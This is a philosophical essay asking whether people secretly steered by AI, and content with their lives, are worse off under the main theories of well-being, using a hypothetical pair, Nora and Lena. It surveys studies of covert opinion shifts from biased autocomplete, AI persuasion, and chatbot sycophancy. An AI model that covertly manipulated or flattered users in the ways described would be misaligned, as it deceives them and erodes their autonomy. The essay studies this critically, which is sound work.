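# What theories of well-being say about people secretly steered by AI

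## What are the theories asked to judge?

Theories of well-being are philosophical accounts of what makes a life go well for the person living it. They disagree about people who are content but mistaken, such as a man who never learns that his friends despise him. Writing on the risks of advanced AI describes such a case on a very large scale, in which AI systems shape what people read, what options they have and what they choose. The people don't know this is happening and feel satisfied with their lives. The question for the theories is whether these people are worse off.

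The answer depends partly on the theory and partly on exactly what the systems change and what the people themselves want. That description leaves both details open.

### Good in itself and good as a means

Philosophers use "well-being" or "welfare" to mean whatever is ultimately good for a person, which covers more than health or mood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry uses two examples to distinguish it from other kinds of value. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is a good feature of the painting, but it is not good *for* the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive the money, but whether giving it was good for the donor remains an open question.

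The word "ultimately" rules out things that are good or bad for a person only as means. Chris Heathwood's *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* gives the examples of clean water and house fires, which make people better or worse off only through what they cause. A theory of well-being is a claim about which things are good or bad for a person in themselves.

Everyone can agree that secret steering might harm people by leading them into poverty or loneliness. A hedonist, for example, can fear it because of the suffering it might cause. The dispute is about whether steering is still bad for people in any way when it has no such results.

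### The families of theory

The usual way of sorting the answers into three families goes back to *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself for a person and only pain is bad, so the best life is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration. Parfit doubted that pleasures as different as quenching a thirst and knowing that one's child is happy share any common feeling. He proposed a view he called Preference-Hedonism, on which an experience is a pleasure because the person wants it while having it. His example is Freud, who near the end of his life refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. Freud chose the worse state of mind if pleasure is a particular feeling,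 but the better one according to Preference-Hedonism. On both views, a difference can matter to someone's well-being only if it changes their experience, and this is the part of hedonism that matters for steered people.

Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want for its own sake. What they want has to happen, but as Heathwood points out, they don't have to feel fulfilled by it. Parfit imagines a man who strongly wants other people not to deceive him. They do, and he never finds out. A hedonist sees no loss, because the man's state of mind is the same as if no one had deceived him. On the desire theory, the deception is bad for him because it frustrates his desire not to be deceived.

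Desire theorists disagree about which desires count. Suppose a traveller meets a sick stranger, hopes the stranger recovers, and never hears of him again. If every desire counts, the stranger's recovery benefits the traveller, which Parfit found implausible. He therefore favoured counting only desires about one's own life, a view he called the Success Theory. He also thought it more plausible to count only "global" desires, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole, than to add up every passing want. A wish to run one's own life counts under both restrictions.

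Objective-list theorists hold that several things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Parfit's sample of goods includes knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. He lists betrayal, deception, manipulation and the loss of liberty or dignity among the bad things. Autonomy (roughly, governing one's own life by one's own reasons) is not among his goods, but a theorist may include it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

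The list theorist and the desire theorist both think deception is bad for the deceived man, but Parfit saw that they explain this in opposite directions. The desire theorist says it is bad for him because he does not want it, while the list theorist says he does not want it because it is bad for him. The difference matters in practice when somebody changes what the man wants.

Parfit closed with a fourth possibility, which philosophers now call a hybrid theory. Perhaps enjoyment is worth little when its object is worthless, and knowledge or love is worth little to someone who takes no interest in it, so what is good for people is to enjoy things that are worthwhile. On some other hybrid theories, satisfaction counts fully only if the person is well informed.

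### Where the scenario comes from

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how AI could go badly wrong without anything resembling an attack. Christiano argues that machine learning is good at reaching goals that are easy to measure, and that it will widen the gap between those goals and the ones people care about. For example, it is easy to measure whether a system has persuaded someone, but hard to measure whether it has helped them learn what is true. Investors who want to use their profits to affect the world may end up with advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have. Christiano expected no clear moment when everyone would recognise that things had gone wrong, partly because looking prosperous is also an easily measured goal.

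One of his contrasts is between "my reported life satisfaction" and a system actually helping someone live a good life. A hedonist can accept part of this, because people may report more satisfaction than they feel. But when the satisfaction is real, the contrast holds only if something besides experience matters to how well a life goes, which hedonists deny.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extended the worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that small, steady improvements in AI can weaken people's means of controlling the economy, culture and the state, such as voting and consumer choice, without an abrupt takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an end state in which people remain numerous and materially prosperous and keep formal authority, but have lost their effective influence.

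*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios like this one for assuming that technological progress will be uninterrupted. But the question about well-being does not depend on whether that criticism is right, because if a steered life is worse for the person who leads it, it is worse however many people lead one.

The disempowerment literature is also mainly about humanity's collective say over its future. An ordinary citizen never had much say in that, and theories of well-being are about how well her own life goes. A better test of the theories is to look at one person and exactly what an AI system does to her.

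### Hidden steering

In hidden steering, an AI system deliberately shapes a person's choices, beliefs or desires, and the person never finds out. The steering is deliberate if the system selects its actions for their effect on the person, even if it has no conscious plan. Christiano's example of persuasion fits this definition. Someone builds a good predictive model of a voter called Bob, then searches for actions that will lead Bob to vote for Alice. Hidden steering is narrower than gradual disempowerment because it excludes slow cultural drift that no system selects for, even if AI causes that drift.

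Steering can take three routes, which often run together in practice but raise different problems for the theories.

- **Arranging options.** The system settles which jobs, invitations or candidates a person comes across. Everything she believes about each option may be true, and she picks the one she likes best. She does not know that something chose the menu with her choice in mind.
- **Selecting or falsifying information.** The system decides what she hears about her options and about the world. It may lie to her, or it may tell her only true things, picked so that she draws the conclusion it aims at.
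- **Changing desires.** The system alters what she wants, and then she gets what she wants.

The last route can be very hard for the people affected to detect. *Memetic Capture* (2026), a paper on AI and culture, argues that people judge cultural change by preferences that culture itself has formed, so a shift caused by AI looks to them like a change in what they want, and they may never feel a loss. Heathwood describes a case involving one person, who could be seen as either harmed or helped. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them all and stop missing your old life. In this case you are asked first, whereas people who are secretly steered are not.

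Whether present-day systems can do these things is an empirical question, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real chatbot use, provides some evidence. The case only has to be possible for the theories to apply to it.

### Nora and Lena

Nora lives in a country with free elections, an open labour market and a free press, all of which rely on one AI system. The system matches applicants to vacancies, suggests people who might get on, and compiles most of the news. It uses these roles to steer her. Dozens of jobs would suit her, but it shows her three, having predicted which one she will take. It arranges for her to keep running into certain people and to lose touch with others. Before an election, it picks the reports that will lead her to vote as it has predicted. No law or threat keeps her from looking elsewhere, but it never occurs to her that she has reason to.

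She lives in the real world, not a simulation. Her job is real, and her friends are real people who are fond of her. She is happy, believes she runs her own life, and dies without learning of the steering.

Lena has exactly the same experiences as Nora, but no one steers her. She too came across three vacancies, because those were the ones advertised that month. She met her friends by chance, and her newspaper's editors chose their reports with no thought of her vote. Lena is influenced by her circumstances, as everyone is, but nothing selected them for the effect they would have on her. Accounts of autonomy differ on how much this matters to whether a person governs her own life. For now, we will assume that Lena does and Nora does not.

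The case has two versions. In the first, Nora wants, for its own sake, to run her own life, and she keeps that wish to the end. In the second, the AI has removed that wish so gradually that the change felt to her like growing up. She still assumes that her choices are her own, but she would not mind if they were not. To keep the comparison fair, Lena has also stopped caring who runs her life in the second version, but her wish faded without anyone's interference.

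Suppose each woman's lifetime pleasures total 100 units and her pains 20, which leaves a balance of 80. Suppose also that the wish to run her own life, if she has it, has a strength of 10 on a desire theorist's scale. The units are arbitrary, and the two scales measure different things, so their figures can't be added together.

| | Pleasure minus pain | Wish to run her own life | Hidden steering |
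|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, version one | 80 | Strength 10 | Yes |
| Lena, version one | 80 | Strength 10 | No |
| Nora, version two | 80 | None; the AI removed it | Yes |
| Lena, version two | 80 | None; it faded by itself | No |

The case keeps Nora's and Lena's experiences equal to isolate the steering, like a control in an experiment. If Nora were also lonelier than Lena, she could be worse off on every theory because of the loneliness, and we would learn nothing about the steering. If the system made her happier than Lena, the extra happiness might hide a loss. Nora never finds out about the steering because discovery would probably hurt, and the hurt would count against the steering on any theory. This set-up is artificial. Real steering would rarely leave a person's experience unchanged, and a full verdict on a real case would have to include the effects on experience.

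The question here is only how well Nora's life goes for her, which is also separate from whether the steering wrongs her. A stranger who secretly reads your diary may wrong you without making your life go worse, and a better candidate who gets the job you wanted may leave you worse off without wronging you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. A hedonist who finds no loss in Nora's life can still condemn what the system does to her, and someone who finds a large loss has not yet shown that anyone acted wrongly.

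At first glance, the families of theories disagree about Nora. A hedonist would say that she and Lena are equally well off in both versions, with a balance of 80 each. A desire theorist would say that Nora is worse off than Lena in version one, where a strong wish of hers goes unfulfilled, but not in version two, where she no longer has the wish. An objective-list theorist would say that she is worse off in both versions if the list counts autonomy or knowledge as a good, or manipulation as a bad. A hybrid theorist's answer depends on the condition the theory sets. One who discounts satisfaction that rests on ignorance will rate Nora below Lena in both versions, while one who requires only a worthwhile object may rate her no lower, since her work and friends are as worthwhile as Lena's.

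## Can AI shift people's views without their noticing or minding?

The system in Nora's case changes what she thinks, she never notices, and she is happy with the result. Researchers have found some evidence of each of these three things in people who use real AI systems, but mostly in separate studies, and over minutes rather than years.

### Shifts in opinion

Some of the clearest evidence comes from writing assistants, which offer to finish a sentence as someone types. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people in the United States wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

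People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. This was partly due to convenience, since accepting a suggestion is quicker than writing a sentence. But people's stated beliefs also shifted, by a smaller amount, in a survey after the task. Of the people who used the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers. The average opinion moved by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, both small effects by the usual conventions.

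Sterling Williams-Ceci led a follow-up with some of the same researchers, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 people in total. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in education. On a five-point scale, those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions shifted. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less.

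The 2023 study had no record of what people thought beforehand, so in the second experiment the researchers measured opinions weeks in advance. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People's opinions moved from their own starting points towards the assistant's bias, while the control group's did not.

It's unclear why this happens. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or find the biased arguments easier to recall. The difference matters for someone like Nora, because a person who infers her opinion from an essay that AI helped write has changed her mind without finding a new reason to.

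AI can also change minds by arguing openly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. People rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

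The persuader defended a stated policy and the other person could argue back, so this is not hidden steering. But it gives some idea of how much a system can achieve by choosing what to tell people. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to messages about as short and slow as a debater's, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. They concluded that its advantage came from supplying more information more quickly.

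The writing assistants moved people roughly as far as the AI persuaders did. The assistants moved them half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, which is an eighth of the scale, and the persuaders moved them about 13 points out of 100. The topics and samples differ too much for a close comparison, but there is no obvious sign that influence has to be open to be effective.

### Whether people notice

Jakesch and colleagues asked people whether the assistant's suggestions had been balanced and reasonable. Only 10% of people noticed that the assistant was one-sided when it agreed with their own view, compared with 30% when it disagreed. More than half of those it disagreed with still called it balanced. Only 34% of people thought it had affected their argument when it shared their view, and about 20% when it didn't. In the later experiments, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly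 shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of people with a biased assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

The 2023 study also has a small result that bears on whether people could notice a change in their views by looking back. After the task, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had thought about social media before it. The researchers had assigned people to groups at random, so the groups' answers should have been about the same, but they differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on which assistant people had used. The researchers mention this only as a flaw in one of their control variables, and it would need replicating. If it's real, people's memories of their old opinions shift along with their opinions, so comparing remembered opinions with current ones will understate the change.

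In Williams-Ceci's second experiment, the researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Dolan reports that neither message reduced the shift. So the assistant does not seem to have been effective because people were unaware of the bias, at least over one short essay. We can infer little from this about how Nora would react if she learned that a system had chosen her friends, which would be a much bigger discovery.

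The participants also knew more than Nora does. They could see the suggestions on the screen and knew that software was producing them, though most didn't notice its slant or its effect on them. Nora doesn't know that anything is acting on her.

### Whether people mind

The evidence on approval comes mainly from research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter their users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat their behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and unacceptable. After eight rounds of conversation, people with the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a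 point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

Participants given the approving version rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. They also described it as "objective", "fair" or free from bias about as often as the other group described theirs. In a separate experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a written scenario and read a single AI response. The effect on how right they felt was about twice as large, and they again preferred the flattering answer.

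The live experiment compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one and had no neutral chatbot. Some of the difference in results may come from people feeling less sure of themselves after being criticized and disliking the chatbot that criticized them. However, Cheng and colleagues found that commercial models endorsed people's actions about as often as the approving chatbot did, so the approving chatbot was the more realistic of the two, at least in that respect.

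*Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. Its four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used a language model to classify the conversations. They count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. People's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%.

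The researchers then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had come to believe something false. But the share was well below average when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had written for them. The researchers think the ratings differed because these users often expressed regret, while the users with false beliefs mostly hadn't realised anything was wrong. This fits the idea that people object only to the influence they discover. However, users who rate conversations may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

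In the typical pattern in *Who's in Charge?*, users asked for validation and Claude gave it. Claude more often endorsed what people already believed than made something up. That may be bad for them, but it is quite different from a system that chooses an outcome for someone and steers her to it. These figures therefore don't measure hidden steering.

### From one sitting to a lifetime

The writing task in the 2023 study took about six minutes, and the sycophancy experiment with live conversations took about twenty. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as their topic partly because few people have entrenched views on it. Later experiments covered more divisive issues but measured only short-term effects. Dolan notes that nobody knows whether the shift lasts for weeks, or whether repeated exposure adds to it. Repetition may matter. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional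 and social judgements* found that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves. But a series of experimental tasks is limited evidence about the effects of AI over forty years of work, friendship and voting.

These experiments also tested only part of what happens to Nora. They measured opinions and intentions, but not whether AI could remove a basic wish, such as the wish to run one's own life, as the second version of the case requires. They also did not arrange which jobs or friends people came across. The studies that found people unaware of an influence did not ask how satisfied they were with their lives, which is a much broader judgment than approving of a chatbot's answer.

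Nobody has shown that an AI system has steered a person undetected for a lifetime, but this is weak evidence that it can't be done. Current systems haven't existed long enough, no ethics board would approve the experiment, and a victim who never noticed the steering couldn't report it. The experiments make Nora's case less far-fetched, but they don't show how likely it is.

### What self-reports record

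Most of what we know about whether people are doing well comes from asking them. On a life-satisfaction scale, people rate how satisfied they are with their lives, typically by picking a number. With a thumbs-up, they rate only one conversation. Both ratings reflect people's own judgement, based on what they know.

Suppose Lena rates her life 8 out of 10. Nora has the same experiences as Lena, including reading the question, thinking it over and writing down a number, so she also writes 8. A better questionnaire wouldn't distinguish them either. If a researcher asks whether they run their own lives, both women say yes, and the researcher can't tell from their answers that Nora is wrong.

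For a hedonist this is not a defect in the satisfaction scale, because Nora and Lena have the same level of well-being. People can misjudge their own pleasure, but Nora and Lena would misjudge it in the same way. If a theory counts the steering as a loss, the scale doesn't measure that loss at all. High satisfaction scores therefore can't settle the disagreement between the theories. Treating Nora's 8 as a full measure of her well-being already assumes that nothing hidden from her can make her life worse.

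Telling the two women apart requires information from a source other than the women themselves. In the experiments, the researchers knew who had been using which assistant and could compare groups or opinions over time. In Nora's case, an investigator would need the system's records of why it showed her those three jobs. She fits the definition in *Who's in Charge?* because she has a false belief about who is choosing her options. But the study's method would miss her, because it relies on signs in conversations, such as regret, and hers contain none.

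### Proposals to optimise AI for well-being

Several papers from 2026 propose that developers stop training AI on momentary or average approval and use a better target. Their proposed targets differ, including in whether they would reflect what happens to Nora.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, wants models to learn what each user prefers, from explicit feedback and from signs such as engagement and editing. This is closer to a desire-satisfaction theory than to hedonism. She recognises manipulation and the locking-in of a user's values as risks, and would handle them with safety constraints that apply to everyone. These constraints are needed because the aim of satisfying a user's preferences doesn't rule out manipulating them. In version two, a system that had removed Nora's wish to run her own life could then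 satisfy every preference she had left.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, propose that providers offer an optional mode trained and tested for its long-term effects on users. They define well-being as how far an interaction supports someone's "longer-horizon functioning and life outcomes", and say they are not committed to any one philosophical doctrine. Their examples of good outcomes include less regret, progress towards one's goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. Nora does as well as Lena on the first three but worse on the last, so someone applying the proposal could in principle detect a loss, but only by checking her beliefs about the system itself. Anderson and colleagues point out that validated psychometric instruments can measure several of these outcomes, but where the instrument is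 a questionnaire, Nora will give the same answers as Lena.

As a second safeguard, their proposal lets users choose the assistant's role, get reasons when it pushes back, and overrule it. A system that secretly steered Nora would break these rules, however good her results looked.

Hidden steering conflicts most directly with the standard that Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues set in *Positive Alignment* (2026). They want AI to support human flourishing, which they take to include health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, and they insist that users should decide for themselves what flourishing is. They warn against systems that "steer users in opaque ways", but they don't separate two reasons for the warning. One is that steering damages people's autonomy, which in itself makes Nora worse off only if autonomy is part of what is good for her. The other is that people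 should set the goals, not developers or their systems, which is a claim about who has the authority to decide rather than about how well Nora's life goes.

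## Does hedonism find any loss in a pleasant steered life?

Hedonists hold that autonomy is good for Nora only as a source of pleasure. *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (Bramble 2016) defines hedonism as the view that any two beings who felt the same pleasures and pains must also be alike in every respect in which their lives as wholes went well or badly for them. This definition also fits the view that pain is good and pleasure is bad, so Bramble invites readers who dislike this to add that pleasure is good and pain is bad.

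Since Nora and Lena have the same pleasures and pains, hedonism counts their lives as equally good in both versions of the case. Because they are equal "in every respect", a hedonist can't say that the steering made Nora's life slightly worse in one way and that a gain elsewhere made up for it. If the steering had left Nora with a balance of 81 instead of 80, a hedonist who simply adds up pleasures and pains would say that she had the better life.

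Comparing Nora with Lena shows whether steering is bad in itself. Bramble takes harming someone to mean making her whole life worse in some respect than it would otherwise have been, so to find out whether steering harmed Nora, we have to compare her life with the one she would have led if the system had left her alone. Suppose she would have found a job she loved and ended with a balance of 95. Then the steering left her 15 units worse off, and a hedonist can call that a harm. If she would have drifted into dull work and ended with 60, the steering left her 20 units better off. Any complaint a hedonist makes on Nora's behalf has to be about a difference of this kind.

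### What makes an experience a pleasure

Hedonists disagree about what pleasure is. On a felt-quality theory, which Bramble favours, an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels. On an attitude-based theory, such as Parfit's Preference-Hedonism, it is a pleasure because of the person's attitude to it. In Heathwood's version, a sensation is a pleasure if and only if the person having it wants, for its own sake, that very sensation to be occurring.

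The usual objection to felt-quality theories is Parfit's doubt that very different pleasures share any feeling. Bramble answers that people are poor at inspecting their own experience. In *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being*, he suggests that the feeling of pleasure may be scattered through an experience in amounts too small to pick out. He also thinks we want an experience because it is pleasant, so attitude-based theories get the explanation backwards when they say that wanting it makes it pleasant.

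On felt-quality theories, pleasure is a matter of how experiences feel, so Nora and Lena, whose experiences feel the same, have the same pleasures and are equally well off. On attitude-based theories, two people's pleasures could differ even if their experiences felt exactly alike, because only one of them might want hers to be occurring. Bramble counts this against attitude-based theories because it conflicts with the experience requirement, the claim that two people cannot differ in well-being unless their experiences feel different. But Nora and Lena have equal totals of pleasure on either theory, so they are still equally well off, and hidden steering gives no reason to think they differ in how much they want what they are feeling. The wish that the AI removes in version two is about who runs Nora's life, so removing it need not change her attitude to any sensation.

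The choice of theory matters more for how a system could raise Nora's well-being. In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2003) imagines an angel offering a soul either the life of the composer Haydn or the life of an oyster, which would last as long as the soul liked but have only faint pleasures, like those of floating very drunk in a warm bath. The angel then offers to make the soul intensely desire the oyster's experiences. Crisp, who accepts an attitude-based theory, concedes that this would make the oyster's life better for that soul, because on his account a stronger desire for an experience means more enjoyment. By the same reasoning, a system could improve Nora's life by making her want the feel of a dull afternoon more strongly. On a felt-quality theory, this would not benefit her unless the afternoon also felt better.

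In version one, an attitude-based theory must also explain why wanting an experience makes it good for Nora but wanting to run her own life doesn't make that good for her. The handbook chapter *Hedonism* (2015) treats this as a serious but indecisive objection, since hedonism might turn out to be a desire theory arbitrarily restricted to experiences. Crisp replies that an experience is good because it is both an experience and liked, and that the restriction isn't arbitrary because hedonism begins from the intuition that only conscious experience matters. This reply is consistent, but it gives someone who lacks that intuition no reason to accept the restriction. Felt-quality hedonists avoid the problem because they don't explain the value of pleasure by desire.

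### The risk of discovery

A hedonist can object that Nora's happiness is fragile, because she would be less happy if she found out about the steering. Suppose that her balance would be 80 without steering and 84 with it, as long as it stays secret. Discovery would lower her balance by 40, because she would be distressed and would lose some of the pleasure she takes in her work and friends. If the chance of discovery is 5%, her expected balance is 84 − (0.05 × 40) = 82, which is still higher than without steering. At a 10% chance, her expected balance is the same with or without steering, and at 20% it falls to 76. If the steering adds no pleasure, as in our original case, any chance of discovery lowers her expected balance. A 5% chance would lower it from 80 to 78.

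These figures describe Nora's prospects, and they matter to anyone deciding whether to allow the steering. But in the life she actually has, Nora dies without finding out, so she never loses any of the 40 units.

*Hedonism* replies with a case in which discovery is impossible. It first describes a businessman who is happy only because he doesn't know that his colleagues think him incompetent and his family doesn't respect him. It then makes him an astronaut on a one-way mission, already out of contact with everyone. His pleasures are now secure, but his life still seems to lack something. A competent system could give Nora much of the same security. On a hedonist view, better concealment would then improve her prospects, and telling her the truth would harm her unless later pleasure made up for the shock.

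### Mistakes by the steerer

The system in our example predicts which job Nora will take, not which job she would enjoy most. It could accurately steer her into a life with a balance of 70 when one of the jobs it hid would have given her 90. That would be a hedonic loss, and Nora would have no reason to suspect it.

Bramble describes a subtler kind of mistake, in reply to Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that feeds people whatever experiences they would like. He argues that such a machine might not be able to supply the full pleasures of love and friendship over many years. People who don't really love you get small things wrong. They are too patient or not patient enough, and they miss chances to comfort you or make you laugh. You enjoy their company less, even if you never work out why. His example is the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero grows up among skilled actors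 and is miserable until he meets a woman who actually likes him.

If Bramble is right, a system that surrounded Nora with imitation friends would probably deprive her of much pleasure. But Nora's friends are fond of her, and the system only arranged for them to meet. Bramble also accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated machine might work out how to behave in exactly the right ways, and that plugging in would then be best for the person. He adds that we shouldn't put much trust in contrary intuitions, because we have no clear idea how a machine could do this. His objection to imitation therefore depends on what imitators can do.

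### Feeling satisfied without being happy

Nora says she is happy, but she could be wrong. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2007) argues that people make gross and lasting mistakes about their own current experience, even when they reflect carefully. In one example, his wife remarks that he seems angry about doing the dishes again. He sincerely looks for the anger, can't find it and denies it. But he thinks she is right, because she reads his face better than he reads his own mind. He also suspects that most people have a poor sense of what brings them pleasure and suffering.

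Haybron, in *Do we know how happy we are?*, likewise argues that we should take seriously the possibility of widespread errors about how happy we are, and that moods we can't detect can greatly affect the quality of our experience. One of his examples is a refrigerator that whines so constantly that its owner stops hearing it. When it falls silent, she realises that the noise had been spoiling her day.

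Philosophers disagree about the refrigerator case. Heathwood (2017), in *Unconscious Pleasures and Attitudinal Theories of Pleasure*, argues that the owner must have been weakly aware of the noise, since she noticed when it stopped, and that this was enough for her to dislike it. He needs this because, on his theory, a sensation she had no attitude towards couldn't have been unpleasant. Bramble (2019), in *Unknown pleasures*, replies that we can first become aware of something as it ends, as when someone walks into a café while a favourite song is fading out. Fred Feldman denies that the owner was having an unpleasant experience, but Heathwood and Bramble both accept that she was. If they are right, people can be worse off than they think by a hedonist's own standard.

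Suppose the friends the system chose for Nora are agreeable but leave her slightly tense, which adds 15 units of pain over her life that she never notices. Her balance is then 65, though she still rates her life 8 out of 10. A hedonist can regret this, and can blame the steering for it if Nora would otherwise have had easier friendships. This matters in practice because a system that learned only from people's ratings could raise those ratings while making people less happy.

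It doesn't distinguish Nora from Lena, however, because Lena would have the same unnoticed tension. A better system would also look beyond what Nora reports, perhaps by reading her face as Schwitzgebel's wife reads his. The evidence of error can even support steering. Haybron infers that people may be less competent at pursuing happiness than we commonly believe, and a system that judged Nora's pleasures better than she does might also choose her job better. The room for such improvement depends on how bad people's judgement is. Skidelsky (2014) argues that people are probably reliable in general about their own happiness, though not infallible.

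Haybron has another way to distinguish satisfaction from happiness, but it is not a hedonist one. In *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect*, Haybron (2022) recalls his earlier view that being happy consists largely in dispositions, such as a tendency towards a relaxed or cheerful mood. On that view, Nora might be less happy than Lena if Nora's good mood would collapse without the system's help while Lena's would survive a run of bad luck. But if neither woman's mood is ever tested in this way, the difference never affects what they feel, so a hedonist gives it no weight.

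### Repeated pleasures and higher pleasures

So far a hedonist has found nothing wrong with a steered life that contains enough pleasure. Bramble thinks the kinds of pleasure matter too, and that a pleasure that feels no different from earlier ones adds nothing in itself to how well a life goes. Someone might laugh as hard as ever at a silly sitcom episode she has seen many times, yet rewatching it seems a waste of her time. Love, learning and art contribute more than bodily pleasures partly because they keep supplying new kinds of pleasure.

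This gives a hedonist reason to worry about a system that finds out what Nora likes and keeps supplying it. Suppose 40 of her 100 units of pleasure come from many evenings that all feel the same. Bramble doesn't offer a formula, but on his view nearly all of those 40 units add nothing directly to her well-being. They might still help indirectly, by relaxing her or keeping her going until something new comes along.

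The claim is hard to accept in full. Bramble considers someone who enjoys her coffee every morning, and replies that pleasures that seem identical often contain something slightly new. That may be true of many cups of coffee, but it doesn't explain why one that was exactly as good as yesterday's should count for nothing. His final statement of the theory treats pain the same way, so one life is worse than another in some respect only if it contains a kind of pain the other lacks, or the same kind to a higher degree. It seems to follow that ten years of an unchanging headache are no worse in themselves than a day of it. A more moderate view, on which repetition reduces a pleasure's value without removing it, would avoid the harshest of these results and still favour variety.

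Either way, Lena's pleasures are as varied as Nora's. A system designed to promote variety could provide more of it than chance would, by introducing Nora to new people and unfamiliar music whenever her pleasures became repetitive.

John Stuart Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures similarly implies that a steered life could be poor despite a large total of pleasure, if the system filled it with lower pleasures. Mill held that one pleasure can be more valuable than another even when there is less of it. On his test, a pleasure is higher in quality than another if all or almost all people who know both firmly prefer it and wouldn't give it up for any quantity of the other.

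Critics say this puts Mill in a dilemma. If the higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, the difference in quality is just a difference in quantity. If they are better because they are nobler, something other than pleasure makes them good, and he is no longer a hedonist. Crisp thinks Mill can escape. A reader may judge that no amount of cold lemonade could match her enjoyment of *Pride and Prejudice*, and explain this by the novel's wit and characterization. Those qualities explain what she enjoys and why she enjoys it so much, but her enjoyment still makes reading the novel good for her.

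Whether Mill's view is still hedonism depends on what makes one pleasure higher in quality than another. If higher pleasures are different experiences from lower ones, the view satisfies Bramble's definition, and Nora and Lena are equally well off because they have the same experiences. If two pleasures can feel identical but differ in quality because one has a worthier object, the view fails the definition. *Hedonism* notes that some philosophers would still call it hedonism, because experiences remain the only source of well-being while other facts determine how much each one counts. Feldman's proposal to give less weight to pleasures taken in falsehoods is a view of this sort. It could rank Nora below Lena, but it would have to give up the claim that how a life feels settles how well it goes.

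Mill's test doesn't show a loss in Nora's life either. Judges who had lived both her life and Lena's would have no reason, from the experience alone, to prefer either. If they then learned about the steering, they might prefer Lena's life, but because of its history rather than its pleasures. That preference wouldn't answer Mill's question, which was what makes one pleasure more valuable than another "merely as a pleasure".

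### Why Nora still seems worse off

Many people will still think that Nora has lost something, and a hedonist needs to explain why they think so. One explanation is that we disapprove of the system and mistake our disapproval for a judgement about her well-being. *Hedonism* argues that this explanation is unconvincing in similar cases, because deceived people still seem worse off when we set the moral question aside.

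Crisp compares two imaginary people, P and Q. P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and chooses her own course in life, and enjoys all of it. Q spends her life attached to a machine that replays P's experiences. Crisp admits that most of us will recoil from the claim that they are equally well off, and may still do so after reflection. He argues that hedonists can explain this reaction without giving up their theory.

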